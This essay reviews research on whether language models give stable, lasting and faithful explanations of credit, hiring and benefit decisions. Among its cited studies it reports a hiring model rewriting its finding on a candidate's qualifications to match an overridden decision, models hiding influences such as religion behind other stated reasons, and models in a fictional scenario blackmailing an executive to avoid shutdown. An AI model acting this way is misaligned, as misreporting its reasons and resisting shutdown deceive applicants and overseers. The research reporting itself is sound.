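Veldanda also reports the direction of the differences, which is better evidence of unequal explanations because random variation should roughly cancel out. On average, explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and made 1.25 more points. Explanations for Muslims made 1.55 fewer points than those for Christians and used slightly more complex language. Race and age had no significant effect on any of the five measures in this comparison. Four of the 25 comparisons were significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would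 produce about one. This is some evidence that explanations are unequal by gender and religion, but the religion result rests on only eight scenarios.

The number of reasons is also an incomplete measure of unequal treatment. Two applicants could each get three reasons, but one might be told about debts they could pay off and the other about a short credit history that only time can fix. Detecting that would require comparing the reasons themselves and rerunning the model under the same name.

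### The lack of direct studies on current models

Very few studies rerun credit, hiring or benefit decisions with current models and count how often the reasons change. Most recent studies in these areas measure something similar.

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), researchers had models score the same 572 CVs seven times. Up to 18 per cent of the shortlist changed between runs for GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, partly because the models used coarse scores and many candidates tied at the cut-off. Models with reasoning enabled accepted only their default temperature, so an employer could not have set it to zero. Two other systems, JEV and Laya, varied very little or not at all. The researchers compared only scores and shortlists. If they had also asked for a main reason each time and grouped the answers, they could have measured how often the reason for a hiring decision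 changes while the decision stays the same.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) describes a test in which models decided whether people who complained should receive money. The researchers wrote each complaint in 36 styles without changing the facts. Two styles of the same complaint led to different decisions in 3.8 per cent of pairs with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3 per cent with GPT-5-mini. Across all 36 styles, GPT-5-mini's decision varied for 23 per cent of complaints. Style can therefore affect many people's cases even when few pairs disagree.

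Other researchers asked models for reasons but didn't test whether the models would give the same ones again. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compares the verdicts and scores that models gave CVs with and without first writing a short rationale. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines whether changing the facts cited in explanations of refused benefit requests could reverse the refusal.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of models that screen job applicants, comes closer to the question. It checked whether a model's decision and justification fitted the CV, including when someone inside the company asked the model to override its decision. In one example, the model responded to such a request by moving a rejected candidate to the shortlist. It also changed its finding on whether the candidate met all the required qualifications from "not met" to "met", although the CV was the same.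 This shows that a model can change its account of the facts to match a new decision, which is a more serious fault than choosing a different true reason. It doesn't show reasons changing while the decision stays the same, because the decision changed too.

### Which tasks give stable reasons

Reasons are most stable when there is only one sensible reason to give. Shergadwala's results show this most clearly, and a small study outside human resources suggests the same. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. Answers to descriptive questions, such as which data that paper used, had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 between runs. Similarity was about 0.2 lower for questions that required a justification. One paper and one model are a narrow basis, and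 the measure can't separate a new reason from new wording, but the researchers also attribute the drop to the wider range of possible answers.

For loans, this suggests that the reason for a refusal should be stable if the applicant fails a single fixed rule and the file states the relevant fact, such as an age below 18. The reason would be less predictable if the model had to calculate the applicant's debt ratio itself, because the figure could vary as the word counts did. Reasons would probably be least stable when the model makes a general judgment about whether the applicant can afford the loan, since debts, credit history and income could all support it. A bank has little need for a language model to apply a fixed age limit, so it is likely to use one for the files where the reasons vary most.

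## What happens to an explanation when the model is updated or withdrawn?

Suppose the refused applicant writes to the bank ten months later to ask for the reasons, and the bank finds that its provider has withdrawn the model version that assessed the application. The bank could give the file to the current version and ask it to explain the refusal. It would almost certainly get a fluent answer, but from a model that had no part in the decision and might have decided differently.

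### How long model versions last

Ku and Siddiqui checked a list of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The shortest lifespan was 3.9 months and the longest 40.3. A bank has to test a model before using it, so it gets less than the full lifespan. If a model has the median lifespan and the bank starts using it six months after release, the bank can use it for about ten and a half months. The list doesn't cover every retirement, and two of its dates were only planned.

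A model can also be withdrawn from one service before another. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own platform on 19 February 2026, while Google Cloud set a later date for its customers. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, but this doesn't help a bank that can no longer send the model a file.

Customers have little control over when a model is updated or withdrawn. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined the documentation and contracts of five model providers and one hosting company. Their stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months in their policies but gave three.

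### The Retiring Witness data

The most direct evidence on how replacing a model affects the reasons given for a decision comes from *The Retiring Witness*, a dataset by Siddiqui that Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed in August 2026. Four models each decided whether to approve or decline the same 50 cases and gave reasons. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B. Each judged every case three times at temperature zero, producing 600 responses.

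When the same version judged a case again, its decision rarely changed. Each family had two models and 50 cases, giving 100 model-case pairs, and the decision varied in only 2 pairs per family. The text of the reasons changed much more often. In 38 of the Llama pairs and 22 of the GPT-OSS pairs, all three decisions agreed but the reasons were not identical. These counts include any rewording, so they are upper limits on how often the grounds themselves changed while the decision stayed the same.

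Replacing the model had a much larger effect on decisions. Groq, the company that hosted all four models, recommends GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui took each model's most common decision on each case and found that the two models disagreed on 19 of the 50 cases, or 38 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 26 to 52 per cent. Nearly all the reversals went from approval to refusal:

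| | GPT-OSS 120B approves | GPT-OSS 120B declines |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B approves | 5 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B declines | 1 | 26 |

Someone who asks for an explanation has usually been refused, so the bottom row matters most. Llama declined 27 cases, and its replacement, GPT-OSS 120B, declined 26 of the same ones. But GPT-OSS 120B declined 44 of the 50 cases overall. If those 44 had been chosen at random, they would still have included about 24 of Llama's 27. Its agreement with a refusal is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse for the same reasons.

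The two models' reasons had an average word overlap of 0.26 on the Jaccard index, so only about a quarter of the distinct words appeared in both. The index compares wording, not meaning, and the average includes cases where the models disagreed and their reasons ought to differ. The two Llama models' reasons also had an overlap of 0.26, so such a low overlap isn't unique to a recommended replacement.

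Groq also recommended replacing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-OSS 20B, which reversed 32 of the 50 decisions. This comparison is less informative because the old model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so almost any stricter model would have reversed many of them.

Ku and Siddiqui chose these pairings after the data were collected. Siddiqui had first compared the two models within each family and described them as predecessor and successor, but OpenAI had released its two on the same day. The Llama models could write at most 120 tokens, while the GPT-OSS models could write 900 and had reasoning set to low, so some of the 19 reversals may come from the settings. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the model, but it is still a fair warning about replacement, because a bank that switched models would probably change some settings too.

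### Larger tests of new versions

In an early study of the effect of new versions, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared GPT-4 in March and June of 2023. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recall in *Test Before You Deploy*. Code can fail such a test because of extra text around it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model had become worse at programming. The change would still have broken any software that used the code directly.

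The most careful recent study is about marking essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Twelve models then scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Five comparisons between an older and a newer model gave these average changes:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
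|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, but their direction varied. One Sonnet update made the scores more generous, and the next made them much harsher. Agreement with human markers also changed in four of the five comparisons, though Sunkavalli had expected only the average scores to move. After Claude Sonnet 4 had scored the Portuguese essays, its provider restricted access to it, so it could not score a second set in English.

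The models returned only scores, so the study doesn't show how their reasons changed. But many reasons for refusing a loan depend on a standard. "Your debts are too high" depends on a limit, and a harsher version of the model may set that limit lower. The sentence could then be true of the new version's refusal but false of the old one's, even though the applicant's debts haven't changed.

A new version of a model can be better on average and still get cases wrong that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small open models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In each of five updates tested on one set of programming problems, the older version solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the newer version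 failed 10 to 17 of those.

An update can also change which part of a decision a fact affects. Facchini had models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying only the founder's name and university. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it invested, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4, funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. To explain the old model's decisions truthfully, an investor would mostly have to discuss the size of the investment, but with the new model, the investor would have to tell some founders that they may have been turned down because of their university.

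### Changes under an unchanged name

The model name in a bank's records may still be on the provider's list but now refer to a different model. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the version behind it several times, as Abraham and Bucknall (2026) describe in *Silent Updates*. Of the nine providers they examined, five documented names that keep a customer on one version, but only two published a list of which version each alias currently stood for. A bank that recorded only an alias may be unable to find out which version produced the applicant's refusal.

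A model's behaviour can change within months. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

Dated model names are supposed to be safer because each refers to one fixed version. Facchini tested the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 on 5,400 investment decisions in September 2025 and repeated the same prompts a year later. Founders from elite universities received about €17,000 more than others in the first round and €13,000 more in the second. Facchini compared nine such effects of names and universities. None changed significantly on its own under the stricter of two tests, but the nine together did, and a change that large would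 occur by chance about once in 200 times. Facchini detected no change in a further round five weeks later, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation for the earlier change. The evidence would be stronger if Facchini had recorded which model the server reported using in the first round.

A provider can change a model's output without changing its weights. According to Facchini, OpenAI warns in its documentation that infrastructure changes, which it makes a few times a year, can alter the same model's output. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with the same weights but a new safety filter. Faults can also change the output. Chishti and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including routing errors in up to 16 per cent of requests. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*,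 treats both a model's version and the date it ran as part of the system under test.

A chat website can change while direct access to the same model stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which Grok 4 scored a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the website, its scores averaged 33 in October 2025 and ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they averaged 71 and all fell between 70 and 75, although the company had documented no new version. Through the programming interface that businesses use, the average was 24.8 both times. This suggests that the company changed the website's instructions or settings, not the model itself.

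None of these tests looked at stated reasons, but Vasilyev (2026) collected some in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, five chatbot setups scored 40 actions by US presidents and 15 possible reforms, justifying each score in a comment of at most 100 characters. Vasilyev found three changes in the services that users would hardly have noticed. After Mistral moved the account to a new interface, comments on presidential actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, and the model's stated confidence fell by about one point out of five. On five days, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores than usual and used words such as "uncertain" and "contested" about twice as often. On six days, including three of those five, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data,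 and its comments were 16 per cent longer.

The comments were otherwise fairly consistent. Vasilyev used a model's comments on an item to search for the comments it made on the same item in other runs. The searches scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on average, where 1 is perfect and chance would give less than 0.07. This is some evidence that short reasons can stay much the same when a service changes slightly. But a comment on a tax cut will usually mention tax, whatever reason it gives, and Vasilyev accepts that shared topic words explain part of the result.

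### What the EU AI Act requires providers to keep

Ku and Siddiqui compare model lifespans with two record-keeping duties that Articles 18 and 19 of the European Union's AI Act place on providers of high-risk AI systems. In the Act, the provider is the company responsible for putting the system on the market, which may not be the company that supplies the language model inside it.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep documents including the technical documentation, quality management records and the declaration that the system complies with EU law for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period.

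Neither article requires anyone to keep the model version available, preserve its weights or maintain a way to run it. If a system went on the market on the day its model was released and the model had the median lifespan, the documents would have to outlast the model by more than eight and a half years. Even the longest-lived model on Ku and Siddiqui's list lasted only about a third of the ten years.

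An applicant who complains after seven months may find that the model is still running but the log of the decision is gone. After two years, the model may be gone too, leaving documents that describe how the system works in general but can't show why it refused this applicant.

Ku and Siddiqui emphasise that even a complete record of the file, the decision and the stated reasons can't establish what the model would have done with a different file. If the applicant asks whether they would have been approved with half the debt, the bank needs either the old version of the model or the result of that exact test, run while that version was still available.

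### Why a new model's reasons are evidence about the new model

When the bank asks the current version of its model to explain the old refusal, that version receives the file and the fact that the loan was refused, then writes text that is probable given that input. It has no access to the old version's calculations. If it gives the debt ratio as a reason, running it again with lower debts would show only whether debts matter to the new version.

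The bank could first check whether the new version also refuses the loan. If the new version approves it, any reasons it gives for the refusal justify a decision it wouldn't have made. If it refuses, the match is encouraging but may mean little, as with GPT-OSS 120B, which refused nearly everyone.

Two versions of a model can also reach the same decisions in different ways. Kaplan further trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, with a larger share of harmful advice for each successive copy. When the copies could reason before answering, even one trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved no differently in tests from one trained only on correct advice. But measurements inside the models changed steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, and with reasoning switched off, the answers changed too. An ordinary update could similarly change how a bank's model reaches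 its decisions without changing the decisions themselves.

Reasons that the original version gives later have a related weakness, because they also come from a new run with a different prompt. But while that version is available, the bank can at least rerun the original prompt with one fact changed at a time and see whether the decision changes. Once that version is no longer available, the only reasons certain to come from the model that made the decision are those it gave at the time, if the bank stored them.

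The new version's answer still has some use, much as a new loan officer's reading of an old file would. It can point out grounds for refusal that the file supports, and if there are none, the bank should probably reconsider. This does not settle whether the law would accept the answer as an explanation of the original decision. Even an accurate answer may mislead the applicant. Suppose the old version's refusals depended on postcodes and the new version ignores postcodes. The new version may accurately describe heavy debts in the file, but the applicant will not learn that the postcode led to the refusal.

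## Are the reasons a model states the ones that moved it?

Even a stable reason can be false, so researchers have to test the model to find out whether an applicant's debts contributed to a refusal. Most do this by changing the input and observing the output. They may add something meant to influence the decision and check whether the explanation mentions it, or change the fact that the explanation cites and check whether the decision changes. The results can depend on the test, partly because faithfulness measures define different quantities, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues.

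### Planting an influence

In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered multiple-choice options. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), these cues could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for unstated influences on decisions about loans, job interviews and university places. The researchers' software proposed attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in a single attribute. Seven models decided on both versions and wrote out their reasoning. The researchers counted an attribute as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the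 models cited it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

Religion met both conditions when Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 2,500 synthetic loan applications. It approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the file linked them to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of files with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant but decided that the other applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it.

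Since the model judged each version only once, that reversal could have been random. The evidence for an effect of religion is the shift across all the files. The debts may still have mattered, because the model might have approved both applications if the debts had been lower. The stated reason may therefore have been true but incomplete. The models did cite many of the other attributes, so they don't always leave such influences out.

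In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations models give after a decision. They asked three reasoning models for 50 different lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an expected item, here Albert Einstein, which the models normally included more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out. They gave either a mild justification, such as pseudo-scientific groups having misused Einstein's name, or a hateful one about disliking humans. With the inserted sentence, the item appeared in only 7 to 44 per cent of lists, depending on the model and the justification.

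When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models often didn't give the planted reason:

| Model | Gave the mild reason | Gave the hateful reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 71% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 1% |

The models usually gave an unrelated reason instead, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. The mild column is the better guide to a bank's situation, since developers train models not to produce hateful text. The percentages may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues counted only answers that clearly attributed the omission to the planted reason. The researchers also seem to have asked the question even when the item was still on the list. But the experiment shows that a reason can change a model's answer without appearing in its later explanation.

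### Changing what the explanation cites

If a refusal letter cites something missing from the file, the bank can add it and run the model again. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, where the candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, such as which of two films had the director who died later. The model saw a short profile of each candidate, chose one, named another it had rejected, and said what that one's profile lacked.

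In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out a film, giving as its reason that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying when the director had died and asked again in a new session, and the model switched to that film. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original choice. The added date was false, but this didn't matter for the test because the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing.

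The clearest result in favour of the stated reasons came from a run with three small models and 387 questions, each with four candidates. In 25 cases, only the relevant sentence moved the choice to the edited candidate, and in 7 cases only the irrelevant one did, an odds ratio of 3.57 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). The difference remained significant after correcting for 12 comparisons, but it amounted to only 18 of about 380 cases, or 5 per cent. In roughly nine cases out of ten, the two sentences had the same effect.

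The same comparison was not significant with three other models, or when the original models had six candidates to choose from. Even in the successful run, the effect was weaker and no longer significant in the third of cases where the two sentences read about equally naturally. Only four of the 12 comparisons remained significant after the correction. The strongest did not concern the content of the stated reason. An irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the candidate the model had ruled out than to one it hadn't mentioned. The ruled-out candidate may have been the runner-up, so that almost any change could switch the choice to it. A bank that tests a borderline file should therefore also make some irrelevant edits, to see how easily the decision changes.

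A bank can catch some false reasons by comparing the letter with the file, without running the model again. In a pilot with three small models and 40 questions, about 32 per cent of specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Larger models may misread profiles less often.

Errors can also come from the test itself. Rastogi found that the software that read the models' answers had recorded a rejected candidate as the chosen one in 17 per cent of the responses that could be checked. Without a correction, six comparisons would have appeared significant instead of four.

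A decision that stays the same after an edit is also hard to interpret, because the edit may have been too weak. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) examined test sets in which earlier researchers had replaced one step of a model's written reasoning with a mistaken one. More than half of these edits were too weak to expect a different answer. Calling bacon a vegetable, for instance, is a large change in meaning but may have no bearing on the question. If a bank lowers an applicant's debt ratio from 60 to 58 per cent and the model still refuses the loan, the bank learns little about whether debt affected the decision.

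### Asking the model what would change its decision

Many refused applicants want to know what they would have to change to get the loan. A model can answer with a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have been approved if your debts were £5,000 lower". Madsen and colleagues tested such explanations by checking whether the suggested edit changed the model's decision. But an edit can pass that check and still be useless if it changes far more than necessary.

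Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured both properties in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They used prediction tasks with so few possible inputs that they could run a model on all of them. One task was to predict from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000, which gave 1,920 combinations. They therefore knew which changes would reverse each prediction and which of those was the smallest.

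When simply asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, seven models nearly always suggested one that worked, but it was usually much too large. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 suggested the largest house possible in 46 per cent of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models tended to suggest too little. On the income task, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent on average. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 15 per cent of the time.

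Either error could harm a refused applicant. One applicant might give up after reading that approval would require no debts and twice the income, when a modest repayment would have been enough. Another might make the modest repayment the model suggested and be refused again.

The researchers read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning and found that the model never tried to predict its own decisions. It wrote about the classifier as if it were a separate system. Telling the model to predict its own behaviour raised the share of working suggestions only from 21 to 23 per cent. The researchers suggest that training gives models little incentive to learn this skill, so different training might help.

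*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were much better at editing a text to reverse their own answer. Ten Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another. They then tried to change each text just enough to reverse their answer. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 4 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 89 per cent for the largest, and from 12 to 87 per cent for Qwen. Each doubling in size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points.

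This is consistent with the 2025 results, where the models also nearly always succeeded if large changes were allowed. A model that is competent in English can make a bad review positive by replacing "dull" with "engaging", and almost any classifier would then change its answer. Kalyvas and colleagues checked that the edited text stayed close to the original, but they couldn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked. Their results are good evidence that larger models can identify which words matter for the task, but weaker evidence that they can identify the point at which their own decisions change, which is what a loan applicant needs to know.

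Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to first list the words responsible for their answer and then edit only those words. The edits then overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked as important, but they didn't reverse the answers more reliably. An explanation can therefore become more convincing to people without becoming more faithful.

### Explanations that help predict decisions

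Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the most favourable evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model gives debts as its reason for refusing a loan, an observer should be better able to predict its decision on an applicant with fewer debts.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models, including some of those tested, acted as observers. Each saw the tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

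gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 6 out of a possible 20 points, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the models. Explanations from the better models corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes.

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even if it doesn't reflect how the tested model reached its answer. To check this, the researchers substituted explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and for the GPT-5 family it went from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. The models' own explanations therefore contained some extra information about their behaviour. But the substitutes provided roughly 90 per cent of the benefit, so most of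 it came from information that another capable model could supply by looking at the case and the answer.

The averages also hide some bad explanations. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation, though some might have been wrong without it. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people at risk, it swerved. A bank could reasonably use its model's explanations to learn about the model's general tendencies, but they are less reliable for telling one applicant why they were refused.

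### How random variation affects the tests

All these tests compare what a model does before and after a change, so random variation can look like an effect. Suppose the bank's model refuses a borderline file in 70 per cent of runs. The bank gets a refusal that cites the applicant's debts, lowers the debts in the file, runs the model once more and gets an approval. Even if the debts had no effect on the decision, the model would approve the changed file in 30 per cent of runs, and the false reason would pass the test.

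The remedy is to run both versions many times. If the model refuses the original file in 14 of 20 runs and the edited one in 4 of 20, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the loan example, where all 20 runs ended in refusal, even a single approval after the edit would be fairly strong evidence that the edit mattered. If a model also writes the edited file, the wording it chooses adds another source of variation. *LIBERTy* (2026) warns that changing one detail in the instructions can produce an entirely different story, and recommends either removing the randomness or averaging over several versions.

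Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that many faithfulness tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Language models complicate this assumption because one model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input. They therefore conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. For the same reason, testing one letter doesn't show whether the other 19 are faithful, since they may cite different grounds.

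However, randomness seems to explain only a minority of the failures. Mayne and colleagues' 2026 study estimated the gain for an ideal observer who always predicted a model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal gain was 78 per cent and the actual gain was 36 per cent. Randomness therefore accounted for about a third of the gap between the actual gain and a perfect score, and about a seventh for Gemma 3 27B. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues' 2025 study reworded the income question in 50 ways. Of Llama 3.3 70B's failed suggestions about what would change its decision, 91 per cent failed under every wording.

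### Does disagreement between runs show that a reason is false?

The loan letters can give different reasons and all be true if each claims only that its reason counted against the applicant. But a letter that names *the main* reason claims more. If the bank asked for the decision before the explanation, all 20 letters describe the same calculation, apart from rounding differences. If that calculation had one main reason, at most 9 of the letters named it, and the rest were wrong.

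If the bank asked for reasons before the decision, all 20 letters could be right, because the text about debts may have caused the decision in one run and the text about the short credit history in another. The experiment with planted reasons supports part of this argument, since inserting text into a model's reasoning changed its answers.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found evidence from job screening that a model's stated reasons can affect its decision. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT post, then restarted it from each sentence of its reasoning to see how that sentence changed the chance of an interview. Sentences describing a candidate as overqualified reliably lowered that chance. This is better evidence than counting which sentences come before a refusal. "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a refusal 99 per cent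 of the time but has almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning has already led to the refusal.

The opposing argument is that the model settles on a decision early and composes all the reasons to fit. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict with high accuracy whether two reasoning models would use an external tool, using the models' internal numbers before they had written any reasoning. These early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its reasoning was almost as similar as when its answers matched, except with GPT-4o. If nearly the same reasons can accompany either answer, they probably don't explain why the model gave one and not the other.

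Macar and colleagues also found that some stated reasons had little effect on what models did. In a fictional scenario, models threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down, and some wrote that their own survival came first. Removing these statements about survival barely changed how often the models used blackmail, and sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect.

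Which argument is right may depend on how hard the case is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that two large models often settled on an answer early when a question only required recall, but reasoned more genuinely on hard scientific questions. The reasons a model gives for an obvious refusal may therefore be more likely to come after the decision than its reasons for a borderline one.

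The two arguments can also both be partly true. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint and gave it to the same model without the hint. The more of this text they transferred, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, even though the text never mentioned the hint. In the hiring test, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5 per cent of the effect of changing a candidate's name from a white man's to a Black woman's. A sentence can therefore be a cause of a decision while something unmentioned makes the model more likely to write it. For example, "short credit history" might lead to a refusal in one run, but the model might have written about it because of the applicant's postcode.

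Researchers can test the two arguments by altering the model's reasoning while leaving the file unchanged. If each run's decision has its own cause, removing the passage about debts from a run that relied on it should make refusal less likely. If the model composes its reasons after deciding, the removal should make little difference. Researchers have to restart the model many times and discard runs where it raises the removed point again. They also need decisions that vary between runs. Macar and colleagues chose files for which the model recommended an interview about half the time. If the model always refuses a file, removing one passage may change nothing because the remaining passages are enough to produce a refusal, so researchers would have to measure small changes in the probability of "refuse".

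Reading the model's internal numbers can help, but the timing matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) cautions that there may be no explanation to detect before the reasoning starts, while a reading taken at the end may only pick up words the model has already written. A bank that normally asks only for a decision also can't find the cause of that decision by rerunning the file with a request for reasons first, because the request can change the decision. In the housing experiment in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), asking for reasons first changed between a fifth and more than a third of the models' main choices.

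If the bank asks for the decision before the reason, it can't determine from the split of 9, 7 and 4 which ground affected the refusal. To find out, it has to change the debts, credit history and income in the file, separately and together.

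## Can several different explanations of one decision all be true?

Changing the facts in a file one at a time can make every one of them look irrelevant. Suppose a bank always refuses anyone whose debt ratio is above 40 per cent and anyone with less than two years of credit history. An applicant with a ratio of 60 per cent and eight months of history breaks both rules. Lowering only the debts or lengthening only the credit history still leads to a refusal, because the applicant still breaks the other rule. The bank approves the application only if both facts change. This refusal is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one cause and each would have been enough alone.

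A letter that cites only the debts and one that cites only the short credit history are both true, but neither is much use to the applicant. Someone told only about the debts could spend a year paying them off, apply again with 20 months of credit history, and be refused because that history is still too short, which the bank could have told them the first time.

### Sufficient reasons and counterfactual explanations

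A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever else the file contains, but would no longer guarantee it if any fact were removed from the set. The debt ratio and the short credit history of the applicant above are each a sufficient reason. A sufficient reason can also combine several facts. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* gives an example from US food assistance, where the rules exclude people who study at least half-time and meet no student exemption, though neither fact is enough on its own.

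A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the application to be approved. For this applicant, that is a debt ratio of at most 40 per cent and at least two years of credit history.

An explanation gives the applicant recourse only if it cites at least one fact from every sufficient reason for the refusal. If it cites none from one of those reasons, the applicant can change every cited fact and that reason will still guarantee a refusal. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts could reverse the decision, the remaining facts guarantee the refusal by themselves, so they contain a sufficient reason that the explanation left out. Applying for something else, such as a different type of student grant, doesn't count as recourse.

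Naming one reason is therefore enough when all the reasons share a fact. Suppose the bank waives both of its rules for anyone with a guarantor. The two sufficient reasons for refusal are then high debts without a guarantor and a short credit history without a guarantor. A letter that gives either reason in full mentions the missing guarantor, and finding a guarantor would reverse the refusal.

### The family with two grounds for refusal

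*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* includes a constructed application for US public housing. A family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, each fact bars the family on its own. Given the rules and the application, Google's Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home. An explanation that named both facts would have given the family recourse, since it could change both.

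The application comes from a benchmark of seven rule systems. Three cover US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid), and four cover computer permissions, such as who may edit a shared document. The researcher turned each system into a program and ran it on every possible combination of facts. In six of the systems, 95 to 100 per cent of refusals with two or more sufficient reasons had no single reason that gave recourse. In the seventh, every reason gave recourse because all the reasons included the same fact about the person's role.

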